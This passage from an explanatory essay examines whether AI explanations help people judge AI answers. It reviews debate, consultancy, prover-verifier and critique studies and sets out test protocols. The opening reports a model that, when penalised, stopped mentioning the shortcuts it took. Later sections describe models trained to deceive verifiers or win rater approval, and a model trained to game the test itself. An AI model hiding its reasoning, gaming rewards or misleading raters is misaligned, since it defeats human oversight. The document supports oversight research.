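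During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, measured by how often the relevant words appeared, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to about 46. Anyone checking the reasoning for signs of cheating would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

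In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single small run. The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training seems to have led more easily to the second. The same could happen if human raters marked down explanations that mentioned doubts or guesses.

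### Debate and the single advocate

Several proposed remedies are meant to widen the gap between *H* and *F* by making bad explanations easier to spot. Much of this work is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can reliably check the work of stronger ones.

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and each earns a reward only if the judge chooses its side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. If one copy told the tenant that two months' notice was enough, the other could win by quoting the sentence about the twelve months. The tenant would only have to see that the sentence mattered, not find it. Debate works only if the judge systematically favours true arguments over false ones. A judge who could not follow the decisive step would choose whichever copy argued more persuasively.

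*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tests so far. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with a stronger advocate, and so became less accurate.

These comparisons somewhat favour debate, because the researchers made the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted the advocate would be right only 50 per cent of the time, whereas one who always trusted a good model's own answers might be right 90 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested "open consultancy", in which the advocate chooses its own side. With weak language models as judges, debate was not consistently more accurate overall.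 It led to better judgements when the stronger model was wrong and worse ones when it was right.

Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate and compared debate with several alternatives. The strongest gave the judge a separate argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from seeing a case for both sides, which Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations also gave readers.

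### Checkable solutions and critiques

A developer can also train a solver to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. Anil and colleagues (2021) called this approach a prover-verifier game. The verifier learns from problems with known answers to predict whether a solution is right. The solver gets its full reward only for solutions that are right and that the verifier rates as likely to be right, so a correct proof gets less reward if the verifier cannot check it.

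In the version that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tested on school mathematics, the solver also practised writing wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and the verifier was then trained on the solutions it had misjudged. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at checking the solver's honest solutions but worse at checking its deceptive ones. The method therefore makes a cooperative model easier to check, but it also produces a model skilled at deception, which developers must keep out of use. Training also requires questions with known answers, so the method can help with other questions only if the solver still writes checkable solutions to them.

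In a critique, a model points out faults in an answer before the rater judges it. The critic might tell the tenant that the chatbot had ignored half of the clause. The rater can then check one alleged mistake, which is easier than searching for mistakes. But if the critic's reward depends on convincing the rater, it may learn to invent faults, and the original problem returns. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most work on helping evaluators does not include such a test.

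Wen and colleagues examined the internal activity of their programming model, which was trained to win approval, to see whether they could detect misleading output without a rater. Their method was not much better than guessing. However, a similar method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Whether a procedure rewards the truth

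Most of these tests measure how accurate the judges were. Sudhir and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary consultancy is a poor benchmark, and propose measuring the incentive that a procedure gives the model. Their measure is the score a model earns when it argues for the truth minus the score it earns when it argues for a falsehood. A positive difference means that the procedure rewards honesty.

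When the score is simply whether the judge accepts the answer, a model gains *H* − *F* in average approval from being right, where *H* is the share of right answers the judge accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones. If an AI is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is nearly as accurate as one who accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. But the first judge gives the model no incentive to be honest, while the second accepts right answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

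A favourable result still depends on how well the model lies during the test. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may argue poorly for a wrong answer when researchers ask it to, particularly if its developers trained it to be truthful. A model that had learned to deceive without being asked might argue more convincingly.

### When people oversee a model that is usually right

In an influential early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who questioned a language model about hard problems did better than people or the model did alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped. The result seemed to show that people could oversee a model just by talking to it.

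*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version of their work published at the AAAI conference, reanalysed the transcripts. On exam questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On questions about long stories, which people did not have time to read in full, the number of messages made no significant difference.

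Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Someone who knows 40 per cent of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 70 per cent of the time will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82 per cent. That is 12 points above the model, without having caught any mistakes by questioning it. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the same strategy adds only 0.4 points.

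The transcripts cannot prove that people did this, because hard questions would probably have led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers even if questioning the model helped. But the reanalysis shows that a team can do better than either member alone without any real oversight.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on questions that few participants could answer alone, about medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that it answered three out of four correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

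| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| The same, after also reading arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. In an exploratory analysis, however, it made people more accurate when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001), which is the kind of gain that matters most for oversight. The researchers found no matching loss when the model was right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions rose by about 16 points.

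People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group was more confident in the model, which made their probabilities more accurate because the model was usually right. With a worse model, that confidence would have made them less accurate. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference to accuracy.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. Given their overall accuracy of 71 per cent, they sided with the model about 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 62 per cent when it was wrong, a difference of only about 20 points. The 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from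 the model's replies, which would be much harder if its mistakes were consistent.

### Checking the answer online

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had a far better chance to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions in the same subjects, for at least $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated their confidence before and after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of six points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

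The lists did not improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the others (*p* = 0.19), and in the first of two waves of recruits they did significantly worse. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39 per cent of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. One participant concluded that the AI's answer must be right because nothing they found had specifically contradicted it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

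A person who looks for a mistake and finds none has some reason to become more confident, so the participant's reasoning was not foolish. But this does not justify an average rise in confidence in wrong answers. Suppose people start out 75 per cent confident in the AI's answers, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30 per cent of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should become 81 per cent confident, since 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81, and someone who finds one should drop to zero. Average confidence in the wrong answers should then fall from 75 to about 57 per cent. If people judged correctly how much their research could reveal, it would not make them more confident in wrong answers on average.

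Confirmation bias would explain the rise, but so would overestimating how likely a non-expert was to find a mistake about surgery or Lojban in 20 minutes. The remedy depends on the cause. Showing people arguments for the opposite answer might counter confirmation bias, but people who overestimate how well their research finds mistakes may need to see how often it has missed them.

Participants gained more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, so their research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds, or about expert judges. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a leading model that simply chose an answer and argued for it. Everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's reasoning as well as its answer, so the experiment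 cannot show how much of the misplaced confidence came from the explanation.

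## How to design a test

Whether a test can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer depends mostly on its comparison groups.

### What each comparison group isolates

A full test has four groups. Everyone gets the same kinds of question, and researchers assign each person to a group at random.

| Group | What people see | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
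| No AI | The question | | |
| Answer only | The AI's answer | No AI | The effect of the advice |
| Placebo | The answer and an equally fluent text with no relevant content | Answer only | The effect of having something to read |
| Explanation | The answer and the real explanation | Placebo | The effect of what the explanation says |

The no-AI group also shows how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement rates alone cannot show this. Researchers can compare this group's answers with the AI's, which the group never sees, and count the matches. Someone who reads 70 per cent of rent clauses correctly without the AI would match about 70 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones.

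The placebo is the hardest of the four to get right. An explanation written for a different question has the right length and style, but people may notice that it doesn't fit and trust the AI less, as they did when Landes and colleagues gave them absurd reasons. It is safer to restate the question and the answer at length without giving a reason. For the lease, the text might include a description of what rent clauses are for and a statement that this lease has one, then end with the conclusion that the landlord may raise the rent. A pilot study can test whether people find it about as clear as the real explanations.

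Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a placebo to test written explanations of electricity forecasts. The real explanations made readers more confident but no more accurate, and comparison with the placebo showed that the added confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. The readers were language models, so the study is a good example of what a placebo can show but weak evidence about people. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) tested mismatched explanations on hundreds of people. It concludes that the appearance of an explanation may often sway people more than its details, although users who saw poor explanations did make larger errors.

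Researchers should randomise people rather than single questions, because someone who has read explanations for five answers may treat a sixth answer differently even if it comes without one. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show that randomising by question biases results when people gradually come to trust an AI too much, tire of its alerts or learn when it is reliable. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

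They also split the long-run effect of AI help into the effect on first use and the further effect of getting used to it. If explanations improved judgement by 10 points on the first day, but getting used to them reduced that gain by 6 points within a month, a one-hour experiment would measure a 10-point benefit when the lasting benefit was 4. They propose running the trial for longer and having some people start or stop using the AI partway through.

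### A known mix of right and wrong answers

A test needs both right and wrong AI answers, because researchers use the right ones to estimate *H* and the wrong ones to estimate *F*. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. This was a sensible way to study how readily people follow bad advice, but a person who rejected everything the AI said would look like an excellent judge in such a test.

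An even split between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong gives the most precise estimate of *H* − *F* for a given number of judgements. But people may notice how often the AI is wrong and trust it less than they would in ordinary use. Withholding feedback until the end reduces this problem, and a second version of the test, in which the AI has its usual accuracy, would show how much it matters.

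The wrong answers in a test should be mistakes the AI really made, shown with the explanations it gave for them. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI that was wrong about 4 of 15 cases, chosen at random, and used a rule to compute its explanations. They acknowledge that such explanations could not reveal a systematic weakness in the AI, which is one of the main ways an explanation might help.

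### Does it help to commit first?

If researchers ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, they can tell whether people were influenced by the AI or already agreed with it. They can also count how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, which was rare in the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. However, asking first may change how people use the advice, and experiments have found effects in different directions.

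In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some had to choose first and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups identified the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. People without AI identified it 49 per cent of the time. Across all the meals, the three designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57 per cent against 56). They also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than the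 other two.

Asking people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's had opposite effects in two studies. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. Spillner and colleagues recruited 298 people online to predict whether students would drop out of university. Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction from the AI by roughly 60 per cent (*p* = 0.001), with or without explanations. Perhaps experts defend a diagnosis they have already made, while people with less at stake welcome a second opinion, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

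*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 physicians, found no significant difference in overall diagnostic scores between physicians who saw the AI's opinion first (85 per cent) and those who gave their own first (82 per cent). Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, and the transcripts suggest that these answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A test of explanations should therefore never show the AI a participant's first judgement.

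Other designs meant to make people think have also had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), ten-second pauses reduced overreliance when people's trust was high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric risk decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a plausible reason for caution, which is that deciding first can improve how much people rely on an AI overall without helping them recognise when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

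The first judgement is still worth collecting, as long as every group gives one. Otherwise researchers might mistake the effect of committing first for the effect of the explanation. They can also let a random half of each group skip the first judgement and check whether explanations have a similar effect in both halves. Detecting a difference in that effect between the halves takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample, so in most studies this will only be a rough check.

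### Payment and the option to decline

Participants who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to check anything. Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of financial incentives in experiments that asked each person six questions about films. In the third experiment, people in the paid groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They saw a reminder of these terms before every question.

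| Third experiment | Without payment for accuracy | With payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct answers, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |

Financial incentives made people more careful, but fell far short of offsetting the effect of having the AI. A test without incentives will therefore probably exaggerate how much people defer to the AI, though people should still defer a lot in a test that includes them.

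The option to decline matters because, without it, a guess looks the same as a firm belief. But the payments must make declining worthwhile. If a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *c* and declining earns nothing, people should answer only when their chance of being right is above *c* / (*g* + *c*). With equal stakes this threshold is 50 per cent, and one answer to a yes-or-no question is always at least that likely, so nobody gains by declining. If a wrong answer costs 30 cents and a right one earns 10, people should decline whenever they are less than 75 per cent sure.

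### People who can check, and people who don't read

Some participants will be able to work out the answer themselves. Excluding them would make the results irrelevant to people like them, but averaging them with everyone else could hide an effect. Before showing the AI's answer, researchers should ask participants how well they know each problem, as Palod and colleagues did, and plan a separate analysis for each level of knowledge. The question should come first because a fluent explanation can make people believe they understood the problem all along.

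Participants should also be able to check the AI's answers in the ways real users can, such as by reading the full lease. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Timing both checking and solving in a pilot, with different people, would show which questions meet that condition.

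Many people barely read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. The instruction was in the easiest question, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so it was reasonable to skip the explanation. Fast participants were also no less accurate than slow ones. Researchers should record reading times and keep everyone in the main analysis. If they drop people who didn't read the explanations, the groups will no longer be comparable, because the group shown only the AI's answer has no explanations to read and so can't be filtered in the same way.

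People who leave partway through cause a similar problem. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 94 per cent of attentive participants finished when they worked without AI, but only 65 per cent did when they had to consult an AI that prompted them to reflect. Those who stayed may well have been more patient, and patience could improve decisions with or without the AI. Keeping the groups' tasks equally long helps, and the placebo can also be used for this.

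### How many people

Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-point improvement in *H* − *F* between two groups. Let each group make *n* judgements of right answers and *n* of wrong ones. The variance of a share is at most 0.25/*n*, so the variance of *H* − *F* is at most 0.5/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two groups is at most 1/*n*. The standard error is therefore 1/√*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

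2.8/√*n* = 0.10

*n* = 28² = 784

If everyone judges four right answers and four wrong ones, each group needs 196 people, which gives 784 judgements of each kind. The number rises to about 261 people per group if everyone judges six right answers and two wrong ones, because each person then judges fewer wrong answers.

This assumes that every judgement is independent, but some people are consistently better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general tendency to accept answers matters less, since it raises *H* and *F* together and largely cancels out. If people's true gaps vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the number needed per group, with *m* right and *m* wrong answers each, is roughly:

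*N* = 2 × (0.5/*m* + *s*²) × (2.8/0.10)²

With *m* = 4 and *s* = 0.2, *N* is about 259. Giving each person ten answers of each kind would reduce it to about 141, but adding more questions could never bring it below 63.

By the simpler formula, Palod and colleagues' experiment, with groups of 25, could reliably detect only a difference of 28 points or more. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people per group making 50 decisions each, but their income AI was right 84 per cent of the time. That left only about 400 decisions per group where the AI was wrong, so the experiment could not reliably detect a difference much below 11 points.

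### A protocol for questions with a known answer

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot's explanations help tenants understand their leases.

1. Collect yes-or-no questions about real clauses, and have two housing lawyers answer each one separately. Keep those on which they agree.
2. Put the questions to the chatbot and save its answers and explanations. Choose 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones at random. If the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, finding 40 mistakes takes about 800 questions.
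3. Write a placebo for each answer and test it in a pilot.
4. Publish the planned analysis. The main measure is *H* − *F*, and the main comparison is between real explanations and answers alone.
5. Recruit 260 tenants for each of the four groups. Give each person four questions the chatbot got right and four it got wrong, in random order, with the full lease.
6. For each question, ask how well they know the subject, what their answer is and how sure they are. Then show the AI material for their group and ask again. The no-AI group simply reconsiders, which shows how much people improve with a second look.
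7. Pay for one judgement, chosen at random from all the first and final ones, so that every judgement is worth taking seriously. Allow people to decline, and make mistakes cost more than right answers earn.
8. Count a final answer that matches the chatbot's as acceptance. Report *H*, *F* and the share who declined, and keep everyone in the group they started in.

Suppose the answer-only group accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. The explanation group might produce any of these results:

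| *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 46% | 30 | Help |
| 80% | 60% | 20 | Mere persuasion |
| 70% | 50% | 20 | Neither |
| 75% | 65% | 10 | Harm |

Explanations count as help only if they produce a statistically significant increase in *H* − *F* over the answer-only group. If the placebo group improves just as much, people benefited from having something to read, not from the chatbot's reasons. If explanations merely persuade, people accept more correct and incorrect answers without getting better at distinguishing them. Persuasion can still raise accuracy if the chatbot is usually right, so researchers should report that gain separately.

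A non-significant result alone does not justify a verdict of "neither". In a study of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a 10-point improvement but not a 5-point one, which would take four times as many people to detect.

### A protocol for questions without a known answer

For questions of policy or value, the reference judgement has to come from the participants. BIT's experiment included two versions of a moral dilemma about a runaway train. Among people who saw the milder version first, those with the reflective AI answered the two versions more consistently. Consistency may be a good sign, but the researchers did not ask people later whether they stood by their answers. The following protocol includes that follow-up and uses eight housing proposals, such as a rent cap.

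1. Commission a briefing on each proposal from an organisation that runs citizens' deliberations. Advocates on both sides must approve it, and no AI may help write it.
2. In the first session, ask people whether they support each proposal. For each person, have the AI recommend supporting four proposals, chosen at random, and opposing the other four. Use the same four groups as before, and ask for a second decision. Tell everyone beforehand that the AI may argue for either side.
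3. Two weeks later, without showing people their earlier answers or the AI's text, give everyone the briefing, including the no-AI group. Half read the case in favour first. Let them question experts from both sides and sleep on it before they decide again.
4. Ask a random tenth of them once more a week later, to see how stable these judgements are.
5. Set aside any proposal on which the order of the briefing clearly changed the verdict, because it has no stable reference judgement.

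Pay people for attending both sessions and for answering factual questions about the briefing, since no opinion earns more than another.

*H* is now the share of recommendations matching people's later judgement that they accepted in the first session, and *F* is the same share for recommendations that did not match. Because the AI took a random side, about half the recommendations fall into each category whatever people's politics.

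Explanations help if they raise *H* − *F* compared with the recommendation alone. For example, people might accept 70 per cent of the recommendations they later endorse, up from 60, while still accepting 50 per cent of those they later reject. If acceptance of both kinds rises by 10 points, the explanations only persuaded people to accept more recommendations. If neither rate changes, and the intervals are narrow enough, the explanations neither helped nor persuaded people.

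These verdicts are valid only if the briefing removes the AI's influence. Researchers can check this by comparing later support for the rent cap between people whose AI argued for it and people whose AI argued against it. If the first group still supports it more, the later judgement is not an independent standard, and *H* − *F* will look too high. The AI may have given people a false belief that the briefing didn't correct, or it may have made a good point that the briefing left out. Fact-checking the AI's arguments could suggest which happened, but researchers should still give no verdict on that proposal.

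Later judgements are also noisy. If slips reverse one in ten of them, a true 10-point improvement shows up as only 8 points. With the same variation between people as before, each group then needs about 400 people to finish the study, which means recruiting about 500 if a fifth don't return.

An important limitation of this protocol is that an AI may argue poorly for a side it would not have chosen. The results therefore concern how the AI explains, not the quality of its own opinions.

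### When simulated readers can replace people

Tests with a thousand people are slow and expensive, whereas a language model can simulate readers cheaply. Simulated readers are useful for finding ambiguous questions, spotting placebos that accidentally give a reason, and choosing which of twenty styles of explanation to test on people. They can replace people in the main experiment only if they respond to explanations as people do.

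Simulated readers can closely match people's answers and still miss the effect of explanations, so matching answers is not enough to validate them. Suppose real people accept 60 per cent of answers without explanations and 70 per cent with them, while simulated readers accept 65 per cent either way. The simulation is off by only 5 points in each condition, but it shows no effect where the real one is 10 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes validation methods that measure how hard it is to tell a model's responses from a person's. A simulation could pass these and still miss the effect.

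Simulated readers may not respond to explanations as people do. A language model processes every word of an explanation, whereas the people in Spillner and colleagues' study spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in nearly half of cases. Many models may also hardly use the explanation. Poché and colleagues found that many of their simulated readers' predictions stayed the same when they saw no explanation. In a small comparison with 30 people, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from accurately simulating people's behaviour.

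Researchers could copy the design of *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots that ran a simulated twin of its human experiment, with one simulated user for each person. In one version, the simulated user ranked the conversations the person had actually had. In the other, it had to hold its own conversations first, which is harder but closer to how researchers would want to use it. In a test of explanations, the twin should reproduce the differences between all four groups, separately for right and wrong answers. A match would hold only for similar questions and explanations, and researchers would need to repeat the comparison whenever the AI under test changed much.

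### Training to pass the test

Once a test matters commercially, developers have a reason to train models to score well on it. The cheapest way is to use a simulated reader's *H* − *F* as the reward, but a model could then learn phrases that raise the score with the simulated reader and not with people. If the questions are public, the model could also learn which ones it tends to get wrong and write unconvincing explanations for those. That would lower *F* in the test without helping a tenant who asks about a new lease.

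Training a model to score well on the test could teach it some useful behaviour. For example, a model that sounded doubtful whenever it was likely to be wrong would deserve a high score. To distinguish useful behaviour from behaviour that only raises the score, an independent body can write new questions for each round, keep them secret until the round ends, and include subjects the developer did not expect. It should also recruit new readers and avoid using the developer's simulated readers.

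The independent body also needs to choose the incorrect answers used in the test and design the answer-only version. A developer could choose incorrect answers so absurd that anybody would reject them. It could also move a warning such as "I'm not certain" from the answer to the explanation, so that the explanation seems to help. If the warning normally comes with the answer, the answer-only group should see it too.
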